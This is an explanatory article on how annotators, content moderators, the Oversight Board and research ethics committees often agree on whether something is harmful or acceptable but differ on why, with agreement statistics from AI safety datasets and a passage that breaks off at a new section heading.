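# When annotators agree a request is harmful but disagree about why

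## What does it mean to agree on a verdict but not on the reason?

Annotators label items, such as chatbot requests, social media posts or court files, for use in datasets and tests. Two annotators can give an item the same label for different reasons, and the same happens among content moderators, on research ethics committees and in courts. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers now ask models to explain why a request is harmful, and researchers often score the explanation against a single reference reason from annotators. A model may therefore score well because it understands harm or only because its explanations resemble those of the people who wrote the reference.

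In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot to write a text message so they can pose as a bank's fraud team and get an elderly customer's passcode. Every annotator in a large pool labels the request harmful. Asked for the main reason, 50% cite fraud, 30% cite the theft of private credentials and 20% cite the exploitation of an old person. Two annotators picked at random would always agree on the label but would name the same reason only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

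### Verdicts, grounds and rationales

A verdict is the overall judgment on an item, here "harmful". A ground is one consideration that counts towards the verdict, and an item can have several; the bank message has at least three. A rationale is the reason an annotator gives. An item's grounds don't depend on what annotators write, so the bank message would still be an attempt at fraud if none of them had mentioned fraud.

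Researchers record rationales in three main forms. Annotators highlight words in the item ("passcode", "fraud team"), pick a category from a list, or write free text. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations in *Teach Me to Explain* and instead used the categories of highlights, free text and a looser class of "structured" explanations, which follow a set format such as a chain of facts. The form limits what an annotator can express. In one of their examples, a race dog runs on a track in the first sentence and around its yard in the second. The annotator explained that the two conflict because a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Neither sentence contains that fact, so highlighting could not convey it.

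A gold reason is the single rationale that a benchmark treats as correct when it scores other rationales. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes voting as the standard way to choose one for hate speech. Several annotators highlight words, and a word stays in the gold rationale only if a majority chose it. A similar vote on the bank message would probably make "fraud" the gold reason, although half the pool named something else.

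The plausibility of a model's rationale is how closely it matches human rationales, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what actually produced the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned researchers against conflating them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

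### Five things "a different reason" can mean

The 50/30/20 split is a fact about what people wrote down. Quite different states of mind could lie behind it.

In the mildest case, the annotators all accept all three grounds and simply chose different ones. One serious fault is enough to make a request harmful, so an annotator can stop at the first she notices. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used this logic to build statistical models of individual annotators. In one version, the model predicts "unsafe" if any one of its rules applies. Real rulebooks also contain overlapping rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has separate clauses against phishing and scams, against soliciting private information without permission, against impersonating real organisations, and against abusive practices that exploit people because of their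 age. The bank message breaks all four, so an annotator who applies that policy on a form with room for one answer has to leave out three other correct answers.

Annotators can also share a reason but word it differently. "Fraud", "a phishing text" and "it tricks her into thinking the bank wrote to her" are one objection at three levels of detail. When annotators highlight text, one may mark "passcode" and another the whole phrase around it. Common measures of overlap compare highlights word by word, and Muscato and colleagues list as a weakness that these measures miss words with equivalent meanings. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that the wording of instructions also affects what people mark. Some projects ask for the words that are essential to a label, and others for words that are merely useful or relevant.

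Annotators sometimes disagree about the reason because the categories overlap. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), a test set of safe and unsafe requests in Arabic dialects, annotators split over whether certain requests were bullying or "harming others", and the paper attributes this to overlap between the categories. Published taxonomies would also sort the bank message in different ways. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) put fraud, impersonation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities under one heading and privacy under another. Counted by those headings, the pool's split goes from 50/30/20 to 70/30, although no annotator has changed her answer. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents an industry benchmark with 12 hazard categories. These include nonviolent crimes and privacy but have no separate category for the exploitation of older people, so the fifth of the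 pool who gave that reason would have to choose another category. Under Anthropic's policy, asking for a passcode under a false name fits two categories, because it is both phishing, which comes under fraudulent practices, and soliciting private information, which comes under privacy.

Annotators can also give different reasons because their principles conflict. Suppose one annotator objects to deception itself, and another objects only to the loss the customer would suffer. They agree about the bank message. But if a bank wanted to send its own customers fake fraud texts, collect nothing, and then teach them what to look for, only the annotator who cares about deception would still object. Their agreement on the original request was a kind of coincidence. Oesterling and colleagues call differences this deep value pluralism, and they distinguish it from ambiguous policy wording and misunderstanding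 of the task. They had disputes over labels in mind, but annotators who choose the same label can differ in their reasons for the same causes. They also concede that the line between ambiguity and pluralism is blurry. For example, a rule that a model's answers should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and whoever makes it precise has to decide whose idea of brotherhood counts.

The stated reason may instead have had nothing to do with the verdict. An annotator might judge the bank message harmful on instinct, then write "fraud" because it sounds like a respectable reason. Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from her labels instead of asking her, partly because of psychology research on how badly people report their own decision processes. If most annotators worked this way, the 50/30/20 split would reflect which justifications come to mind most easily and reveal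 little about why they judged the message harmful.

A clearer list of categories can settle disagreements about where one category ends and another begins. When annotators recognize the same reasons but choose different ones to record, a form that accepts several answers solves the problem. Neither change resolves a disagreement about principles.

### Cohen's kappa, for verdicts and for reasons

Raw agreement flatters annotators, because two people who labelled at random would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

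κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. (Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of annotators and copes with missing answers.)

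Suppose two annotators, A and B, judge 100 requests. Both say harmful on 45 and both say safe on another 45. Of the remaining 10, only A says harmful on five and only B says harmful on the other five. They agree on 90 requests, so pₒ is 0.9. Each says harmful half the time, so by chance both would say harmful on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the requests and both would say safe on another 0.25, which makes pₑ 0.5.

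κ for verdicts = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

Now take only the 45 requests that both called harmful. For each one, A and B name a main ground. Each of them uses each of three grounds 15 times, and they name the same ground on 27 requests. The counts could fall like this:

| | B: fraud | B: credentials | B: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| A: credentials | 3 | 9 | 3 |
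| A: exploitation | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Observed agreement is 27/45, or 0.6. Chance agreement is 3 × (1/3)², or one third.

κ for reasons = (0.6 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.4

So the same two people score 0.8 on verdicts and 0.4 on reasons. Under a popular rule of thumb, 0.8 is "substantial" agreement and 0.4 is "fair", but the statisticians who proposed those bands offered no evidence for them.

The kappa of 0.4 doesn't by itself show how much A and B disagree about why the requests are harmful. Suppose all three grounds hold for every one of the 45 requests, and A and B accept all three but each writes down one at random. They would match about a third of the time and kappa would be about zero, even though they disagree about nothing. Kappa measures how much the written answers agree beyond chance, so annotators whose principles conflict can get the same score as annotators who accept the same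 grounds and pick among them at random.

### Same label, different explanation

Linguists have measured this kind of divergence in natural language inference, a task with much lower stakes. Annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets in which annotators had also explained their choices. A trained helper sorted each explanation into one of eight kinds of reasoning, such as "the text does not mention this" or an inference from general knowledge. The researchers then calculated kappa for the kind of reasoning, using only items on which two annotators had chosen the same label, much as in the calculation for A and B. They also calculated agreement on labels where the reasoning matched, and this second figure was higher in both datasets. Annotators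 often chose the same label for different reasons, but they usually agreed on the label when they reasoned alike.

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, any two of their explanations fell into the same category only 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. Some of this disagreement may come from how the explanations were sorted. Each explanation could have only one category, even if it mixed two kinds of reasoning, and a second person who re-sorted a sample did not always agree with the original categories (kappa was 0.83 and 0.79). The 62% figure is based on only about 25 items.

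The usual name for the phenomenon is within-label variation. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, found it in 16 items, about 13% of their dataset. Hong and colleagues later got their 62% from the same dataset. The earlier study counted items on which annotators gave the same labels but "very different explanations", while the later one compared explanations pair by pair and counted any difference in category. The measured rate of within-label variation therefore depends a good deal on how large a difference has to be to count.

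Even one person can reach the same verdict twice for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had five annotators judge and explain the same items twice, once from a text and once from a picture. In 157 of 850 pairs of explanations, the annotator kept her label but changed her reason, and in 234 she kept both. The reason therefore changed in about 40% of the pairs where the label held and the comparison was clear. The 850 pairs came only from items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted between text and picture, so the rate for ordinary items may well be lower. Still, if someone's reason changes with the evidence she is shown, it is a poor guide to her settled principles.

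Judging whether one sentence follows from another involves people's values very little, which suggests that annotators can give different reasons without disagreeing morally. When annotators judge harm, the gap between agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons can be small. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, kappa was 0.88 for safe against unsafe and 0.81 for the category of harm, a far narrower gap than the one between A and B.

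### Why the reasons now count

Disagreement about reasons matters beyond annotation projects because some guardrails, the models that screen requests before a chatbot answers them, now return reasons as well as labels. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes one, ARBITER, that gives a safety label and an explanation for every request. Its developers consider mistakes in the label or in the phrases it cites as evidence more serious than small slips in the reasoning that comes before them, and weight its training accordingly.

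Researchers have begun to score the explanations that models give for their safety judgments. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similarity measure alongside BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that a model's text shares with a reference text. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 guardrails and, for three of them, checks whether the explanation identifies the evidence in the source text that supports the safety judgment. A model that calls the bank message harmful because it preys on an old woman gives the right verdict and a true reason, but it can still lose marks if the reference explanation cites fraud instead.

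## What do content moderators and safety annotators agree on?

Hate speech researchers often ask annotators to label a post and highlight the words that support the label, so their datasets let readers compare agreement on verdicts directly with agreement on reasons. In HateXplain, three annotators did this for each of 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, labelling them normal, offensive or hate speech. In HateBRXplain, two experts did much the same for 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, labelling them offensive or not offensive. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted words in HateXplain, and 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlighted words in HateBRXplain.

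Alpha was higher for labels than for reasons only in the Brazilian dataset, HateBRXplain, so the two datasets don't show a general pattern of agreeing on verdicts and splitting over reasons. HateXplain's annotators agreed slightly more on which words mattered than on how to label the post. The three-way choice of label may explain some of this, since two people can mark the same insult and still disagree about whether it is "offensive" or "hate speech". HateBRXplain removed that choice, but it also used experts, and two annotators instead of three, so it's hard to say what raised its alpha for labels.

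Highlights may also make annotators' reasons look more alike than they are. A highlight shows where an annotator saw a problem, but not what she thought the problem was. Muscato and colleagues reproduce a one-line joke that combines an ethnic slur for Pakistanis with a pun on "jihad" and a sportswear brand. An annotator who objects to all slurs and an annotator who objects to mocking this particular group would both mark the slur. A third, who objects to the joke treating Muslims as terrorists, would mark the pun and quite possibly the slur. The joke is only seven words long, so their highlights would overlap even if their reasons differed. Word-by-word scoring can also understate agreement, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out. Researchers nevertheless train and score models on these highlights.

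### Verdicts and harm categories

Datasets of harmful requests usually record a category of harm instead of highlights. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains about 334,000 judgments of 99,734 pairs of questions and chatbot answers. Crowdworkers checked every pair against 14 categories, including financial crime, privacy violation and "non-violent unethical behavior", and could choose more than one. A pair counted as safe only if it fell into none of them. Workers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time, before correcting for chance. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so workers labelling at random at that rate would agree roughly 51% of the time, which puts kappa near 0.63.

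Ji and colleagues give no agreement figure for the categories. If a chatbot had written the bank message and one worker had ticked only financial crime while another ticked only privacy violation, the two would count as agreeing in the 81.68% figure.

Two Arabic datasets report agreement on both verdicts and categories. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, agreement was slightly lower for categories than for verdicts, and it varied considerably between categories. Kappa was 0.89 for adult content and 0.87 for fraud, but 0.77 for "harming others" and 0.72 for harassment. The design probably raised agreement. The annotation teams wrote the prompts themselves, with the categories in front of them. Fraud, bullying and hate speech also had only unsafe examples, so an annotator who recognized one of those categories also knew the verdict.

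*SalamahBench* (2026) seems at first to show people agreeing better on reasons than on verdicts. Two annotators judged 500 prompts, and kappa was 0.820 for harmful against safe and 0.888 for a final label with 12 classes. But raw agreement goes the other way, at 94.4% for harmfulness and 91.0% for the final label. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would produce:

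pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

Harmful or safe: (0.944 − 0.820) / (1 − 0.820) ≈ 0.69

Twelve classes: (0.910 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.20

The annotators called most prompts harmful, so they would have matched on about 69% of verdicts by chance. With 12 classes, chance matches are much rarer, so the same rate of agreement gives a higher kappa. *SalamahBench* advises caution in comparing the two kappa values.

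For most prompts, its annotators also confirmed or rejected a proposed category instead of choosing one themselves. They disagreed on only 17 of the 291 prompts that both had called harmful and that came with a specific category (kappa 0.839). It is easy to agree on a category when one is proposed. If a form had proposed "fraud" for the bank message, nearly everyone would have confirmed it, including the 20% who cared most about the exploitation of an old person.

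A category can also name a topic rather than a reason a request is harmful. *DisaBench* (2026) tests language models for harms to disabled people. Its annotators agreed closely on which type of disability a prompt concerned (alpha 0.858) and less closely on whether the prompt was harmful (0.632). People can agree that a request is about blindness and disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it. Many harm categories are partly topics and partly reasons. "Adult content" mostly names a topic, while "harassment" is closer to a complaint about what someone is doing. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, agreement was highest for adult content and lowest for harassment.

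| Source and dataset | Agreement on the verdict | Agreement on the reason | What annotators recorded as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscato and colleagues, HateXplain | alpha 0.42 | alpha 0.49 | Highlighted words |
| Muscato and colleagues, HateBRXplain | alpha 0.75 | alpha 0.62 | Highlighted words |
| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | 81.68% raw, kappa near 0.63 | None given | Any of 14 categories |
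| *ArabicDialectSafety* | kappa 0.88 | kappa 0.81 | One of seven categories |
| *SalamahBench* | kappa 0.82 | kappa 0.84 | Yes or no to a proposed category |
| *DisaBench* | alpha 0.63 | alpha 0.86 | Type of disability |

Only two of the five datasets that measured agreement on reasons show clearly less agreement on why an item is harmful than on whether it is. This only weakly supports the idea that people share verdicts but not reasons, but it is hardly evidence against the idea, because annotators were not asked in any of the five to explain in their own words why an item was harmful.

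### How firm are the verdicts?

Agreement on verdicts depends heavily on which items researchers choose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used borderline prompts that a strong guardrail model had misclassified. Kappa for the harmful-or-safe verdict was 0.55, and 27.5% of the prompts that annotators relabelled got a different verdict. When *DisaBench*'s annotators moved from prompts to chatbots' responses, kappa averaged only 0.31, and it fell to 0.09 for responses in the "pity" category. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 responses. A fifth annotator then labelled 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe.

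The same annotators ranked the harm categories by severity almost identically (correlation 0.99), but one annotator's median rating was 2 and another's was 4. They seem to have agreed on what makes a prompt harmful but disagreed about how much harm is too much. In the bank message example, by contrast, everyone gives the same verdict for different reasons.

Annotators agree more on verdicts when they apply written rules. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.522 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.366 when they gave their own opinion on removal. Annotators sometimes disagreed with the rules, as about 41% of the judgments found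 a violation but only 29% favoured removing the post. Annotators also chose which of 24 specific rules a post broke, but Magdy and colleagues calculated agreement only for the overall verdicts. All ten annotators found a violation in 44 posts, though they may have had different rules in mind. Users had volunteered the posts, and nearly all of these users thought Facebook was biased, so moderators would probably agree more on the posts they usually review.

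Even so, moderators in the same community often disagree. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, found only two earlier studies that measured this directly, both on large Reddit forums. Moderators who reviewed the same comments disagreed on 13% of them in one study and 23% in the other. In 26% to 28% of cases, they differed from the forum's actual decision.

High agreement can come from training annotators to think like the researchers. Ji and colleagues rejected every batch of work for the first two weeks, when workers and researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer was harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers then replaced one broad judgment of harm with the 14 category questions, and agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. Those checks measured agreement between the workers and the research team. The workers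 had also passed an entrance test that required them to match at least 90% of the team's answers, and only 70 of about 200 people got through. Ji and colleagues write that the narrower questions "greatly assisted the data annotators in understanding our intentions". That is an achievement for a labelling project, but it also means the workers conformed to the team's views, so a model that learns to reproduce their labels learns at least partly what one research team considers harmful.

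### Three sources of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues argue that developers need to know why annotators disagree before they can respond sensibly. Each of the three sources of disagreement in their study calls for a different remedy.

Better training and quality control can fix an operational failure, such as an annotator judging a whole conversation when the task was to judge only the chatbot's answer. Policy ambiguity requires rewriting the policy, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote some in a lesson. Disagreement due to value pluralism remains after both steps, and developers then have to decide how to accommodate the different views. Projects that settle every dispute by majority vote treat these three causes of disagreement the same way.

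To infer each annotator's rules from her labels, Oesterling and colleagues took three steps:

1. They had a language model list the words and phrases in BeaverTails that bear on safety, then merged similar ones ("bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition"). This left 483 concepts.
2. For each text, software marked which concepts were present, about ten on average.
3. For each annotator, they fitted a simple model that predicts her labels from those concepts. It assumes a text is safe unless the concepts in it count as evidence of harm.

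Comparing two annotators' models then shows which concepts make each annotator more likely to choose "unsafe". The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy, and also predicted how those labels would change when the researchers edited a text. Applied to DICES, a collection of human safety ratings, the models revealed misread instructions and differences in which safety concerns demographic groups prioritized.

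The concepts describe what a text mentions and deliberately leave out how anyone interprets it. This limits what the method can reveal about annotators' reasons. The annotator who objects to deceiving the bank customer and the one who objects only to her losing money would both react to "bank", "passcode" and "elderly", so their models could look the same.

### How often does anyone write down a reason?

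Outside research projects, moderators rarely record their reasons. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. Of 3.7 million moderated comments, about 594,000 (16%) had an interpretable reason attached to any action by a moderator or bot.

Some of those reasons have little to do with harm. A reader can learn from "Removed with 10+ reports" why a moderator looked at a comment, but not what was wrong with it. Almost 40% of the comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing the entire thread. To make the rest comparable, the researchers grouped 29,000 different texts into 472 clusters and assigned each cluster to a type of rule by hand. Two moderators' somewhat different objections could therefore easily end up in the same category.

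The logs show disputes over verdicts more clearly. About 13.5% of all actions belonged to cases in which at least two moderators had taken conflicting actions, and almost half of those involved a bot. Trolling accounted for nearly 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, while spam and formatting problems were more common among the undisputed. A likely reason is that trolling depends on the author's intent, which a moderator usually has to guess. Most comments never got a second opinion, since the logs contain 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments, or about 1.15 per comment. The absence of a dispute is therefore weak evidence that moderators agreed, and the logs can rarely show whether two moderators removed a comment on the same ground. The 24 communities had also chosen to publish their logs and were mainly political and controversial, so they may not be typical of Reddit.

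Annotators don't volunteer many reasons for their ratings. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for harm, with an optional box for comments. Participants commented on 16.8% of their ratings, and a third of them never commented. Their comments often went beyond the form's categories of bias, violence and sexual content. Some wrote that distorted faces were frightening, or that an image didn't match its prompt. One annotator found red paint disturbing because most people would take it for blood. "Violent" might be the nearest category, but it doesn't quite describe that objection. Since a minority of annotators wrote most of the comments, it's unclear how common such reasons were among those who didn't comment.

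Some projects detect when people agree that something is harmful but disagree about the category. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), a second labeller reviewed each video that the first had marked as harmful. If the second chose a different category or called the video harmless, a third labeller reviewed it. The researchers then used whichever label two people had agreed on, so the final label didn't record disagreement about why a video was harmful.

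A missing reason can make a mistake impossible to diagnose. The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. Its *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram post from an account about queer Arab culture. The post showed Arabic slurs for effeminate men, and its caption said the aim was to "reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Five moderators reviewed it. The first took no action, the second removed it, the third restored it after an appeal, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal.

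The board called the removal a clear error, because Meta's policy allows people to use slurs in an empowering way or to quote them in order to condemn them. When the board asked why three moderators had made the same mistake, Meta replied that it "did not speculate", since its reviewers don't record the reasons for their decisions. The moderators may have missed the caption, or read it and misunderstood the exception, or believed that no caption could excuse those words. In Oesterling and colleagues' terms, these would be, respectively, an operational failure, a problem with the policy and a difference in values. All three moderators were fluent in Arabic, but Meta's guidance was in English, and the board recommended translating it into the dialects that moderators use. That seems sensible, but without the moderators' reasons, the board could only guess at the cause.

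### The apartheid-era flag

Members of the Oversight Board do give reasons for their decisions. *Posts Displaying South Africa's Apartheid-Era Flag* (2025) deals with two Facebook posts from the weeks before South Africa's election in May 2024. One showed a white soldier holding the apartheid-era flag and asked people to share the picture if they had "served under this flag". The other placed the flag among stock photographs of the period, including one of a whites-only beach. Its caption called the period the "good old days" and told people to "read between the lines", followed by a winking face and an "OK" sign, which white supremacists use as a covert signal. Meta decided neither post broke its rules and left both up.

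The board considered two of Meta's rules, and then whether Meta should remove the posts.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Do the posts break the Hateful Conduct rule? | No. They express nostalgia but don't advocate segregation. | Yes. Showing the flag without condemning it supports segregation. |
| Do they break the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals rule? | Yes, as "unclear references" to white separatism. | Yes, as glorification of white separatism. |
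| Should Meta remove them? | No | Yes |

The Hateful Conduct rule forbids "calls or support for exclusion or segregation". The majority prioritized free expression and took this to mean advocacy, so a racist hint wasn't enough. The minority prioritized dignity and read "support" more broadly. Everyone found that both posts violated the Dangerous Organizations rule. The majority thought the posts referred to apartheid favourably but indirectly, while the minority thought the references were direct and cited admiring comments as evidence that readers had understood them.

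Members then had to decide whether removal was necessary and proportionate, a test the board takes from human rights law. The majority said it was not, because neither author was influential, neither post called for action, and experts had told the board that there was no interracial violence before the election. They said Meta could have used milder measures, such as not recommending the posts. They also worried that the ban on "unclear references", which they had just found the posts to break, was too broad. The minority replied that hateful posts do damage as they accumulate, partly by silencing the people they target, and that a private company may remove speech that falls short of inciting imminent discrimination.

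If the board's members were annotators and the form asked only whether each post broke the Dangerous Organizations rule, they would all answer yes, and the dataset would not show the dispute that decided the case. Recording each member's reason as well would help a great deal, since those who saw glorification wanted the posts removed and those who saw only an unclear reference did not. Recording only the preferred outcome would also mislead. The majority and Meta both wanted the posts left up, but Meta thought they broke no rule, while the majority thought they broke one that didn't justify removal.

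Part of the disagreement came from Meta's wording. Some passages of the policy ban unclear references to hateful ideologies, while others imply that only explicit glorification, support or representation is banned. The board told Meta to settle on one explanation. Clearer wording might have helped members agree on which part of the rule the posts broke. They would probably still have split over removal, because they disagreed about how much danger justifies a company taking down political speech.

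## Do ethics committees decide alike for the same reasons?

In the apartheid-era flag case, the Oversight Board's members agreed that two posts broke a rule but disagreed about what to do about them. In a well-known contrasting case, the members of a US government commission in the 1970s agreed on what to do but not on why.

Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Its eleven members had to decide what research was acceptable on groups such as children, prisoners and people in psychiatric institutions. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp recalled in *Children and Clinical Research* (2006) that they made more than 100 recommendations, many of which became federal regulations.

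Beauchamp and another philosopher, Stephen Toulmin, both worked on the Commission's staff. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes Toulmin's account, in which the members usually agreed even on quite detailed recommendations. But when they asked which principles justified a recommendation, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. They knew what they were agreeing about, Toulmin wrote, but "apparently, they could not agree why they agreed about it".

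Benjamin calls this an overlapping consensus, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. Legal scholars call a similar idea an "incompletely theorized agreement". Benjamin distinguishes overlapping consensus from compromise. In the 1980s, Britain's Warnock Committee recommended allowing research on human embryos for 14 days after fertilization and banning it after that. People who thought an embryo had the moral status of an adult and people who thought it had much less each got part of what they wanted. The recommendation alone doesn't show whether its supporters thought it was right or accepted it as a compromise.

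Commission members also have a motive to agree on recommendations that doesn't apply to their reasons. Benjamin quotes the chairman of a later presidential commission and a co-author, who argued that a body whose only power is persuasion must be nearly unanimous to have any effect. Caws (1991), in *Committees and Consensus*, adds more ordinary motives, such as deferring to a trusted colleague or wanting the meeting to end. Annotators who label items alone feel little of this pressure, so one would expect them to agree on verdicts less often than Toulmin's commissioners did.

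### Reasoning from cases

Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the eleven commissioners, drew a theory of ethics from the experience. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they wrote that the commissioners saw things in much the same way as long as they debated particular judgments. Casuistry is the practice of settling moral questions by comparing cases. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), describes how it works:

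1. Begin with a paradigm case, one whose verdict is already settled.
2. Compare the new case with it and note which important features they share and which they don't.
3. Use analogies and maxims from earlier cases to decide the new one.

On this view, principles summarize what people have learned from cases, and verdicts don't depend on those principles. If that is right, it isn't surprising that people with different principles reach the same verdict, because they began from the same cases.

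Beauchamp objects that nobody can compare cases without already knowing which features matter. Suppose someone learns that one person will die without another's bone marrow. More facts won't show that the second person ought to donate it, unless one adds a premise about what people owe each other. The same difficulty arises with the bank message from the opening example, which is a settled case of harm. A bank that sends its own customers fake fraud texts as training also deceives them, but it doesn't steal from them. A casuist needs some principle to decide whether deception or theft matters more. Beauchamp also points out that casuistry fell into disrepute after 1650, when it became clear that rival casuists could justify opposite conclusions.

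If he is right, the commissioners shared reasons as well as verdicts. A Catholic and a humanist might both have objected to an experiment on prisoners because prisoners can't refuse freely, and disagreed only about why free refusal matters.

### Three words in the Belmont Report

The evidence for Toulmin's story, now a standard reference, is thin. It comes from participants, and Toulmin and Jonsen later built a theory that the story supports. Nobody recorded each commissioner's reasons separately and compared them.

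The Commission also published shared principles, as Congress had required. Its Belmont Report names three: respect for persons, which calls for informed consent; beneficence, which calls for weighing risks against benefits; and justice, which calls for choosing research subjects fairly. This looks like a direct answer to Toulmin, since the commissioners did eventually endorse a common account of their reasons.

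Beauchamp, who wrote most of the report, described how it came about in an interview for the US health department's 2004 *Oral History of the Belmont Report*. When he joined the staff, the commissioners had already chosen the three principles, and he remembered "complete agreement on these three words". He asked the staff director what the words meant. The director wasn't sure, doubted the commissioners were sure either, and told Beauchamp it was his job to find out. Beauchamp spent almost two years on drafts, repeatedly checking them against the Commission's other reports to make sure the principles didn't contradict its earlier conclusions.

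Toulmin told HHS in the same series that the commissioners had been too easily satisfied with the wording and had thought too little about how to balance the principles against one another. Jonsen largely agreed, saying in testimony that appears as *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that the commissioners believed in principles but worked as casuists. The Belmont Report therefore weakens Toulmin's claim without refuting it. The commissioners agreed on three headings but may have understood them differently, much as two annotators can both tick "fraud" and have different things in mind.

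The commissioners sometimes reached different verdicts, and in at least one case their principles contributed to the difference. By Beauchamp's account, the Commission stalled for about a year over how much risk researchers could impose on children who would get no direct benefit from a study. Nine of the eleven eventually accepted slightly more than minimal risk, provided that the procedures resembled ones the children had already experienced and that the study could yield important knowledge about their condition. The other two rejected both the result and the reasoning. One of them, the lawyer Robert Turtle, called the majority's rationale "strictly utilitarian" and said it could not justify putting an extra burden on children who were already sick. Beauchamp agreed that the majority had relied heavily on benefit to the public, though not on that alone.

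### One study, many committees

Research ethics committees, which review studies on people before they begin, provide better evidence because several committees can review the same study without conferring. In England, a committee has up to 18 members, including experts and lay people. It can give a favourable, unfavourable or provisional opinion. Provisional opinions are the most common, and mean the researchers must first answer questions or make changes.

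In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) cite earlier studies in which committees were fairly consistent in their opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. They then analysed minutes from two exercises. In each, the Health Research Authority, which oversees England's committees, sent a real application to multiple committees and compared what they wrote.

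Fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the committees' 315 comments into 130 themes, only eight of which came up in more than half of the committees. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. In the other exercise, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who share a bed with their parents. They raised 87 themes, 14 of which came up in at least half. Fifteen committees gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one.

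To put a number on this, Trace and Kolstoe call the widely shared themes "top themes" and give each committee a consistency score:

consistency score = top themes the committee raised / all themes the committee raised

A committee that raised only top themes would score 1, and one that raised none of them would score 0. The average was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes, and 0.32 for a third study, a blinded trial that 12 committees reviewed. Only one of the 47 reviews scored above 0.5. So in a typical review, about two thirds or more of the themes were ones that most other committees had not mentioned.

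These averages are easy to overinterpret because the score penalizes thoroughness. In the sleep box exercise, one committee raised 13 of the 14 top themes but scored only 0.35 because it also raised 24 others. Another raised just seven of the top themes but scored 0.44 because its list was short. The score also depends on how finely the researchers divide the comments into themes. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the less common themes concerned updates or clarifications to the participant information sheet.

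A theme is not necessarily a reason for the verdict, either. Typing errors, grammar and formatting in the information sheet were one of the top themes for the sleep boxes, and presumably no committee refused the study because of them. Trace and Kolstoe also counted a theme whether the committee's comment was positive, neutral or negative. The scores therefore show that committees talk about different things, but not that they decide for different reasons.

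Five committees rejected the sleep box study for different reasons, some because of safety and others because it included vulnerable mothers. For the herbal medicine trial, Trace and Kolstoe couldn't tell from the minutes why some committees rejected it and others asked for changes. They suggest that committees that reject studies without clear common reasons may be acting on intuition.

The verdicts themselves were not especially consistent. On the herbal medicine trial, nine committees gave provisional opinions and six gave unfavourable ones. That makes 51 matching pairs (36 provisional and 15 unfavourable) out of a possible 105, so two committees picked at random would have given the same opinion only 49% of the time. For the sleep boxes, the figure is 61%.

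### Twelve committees and a trial of premature babies

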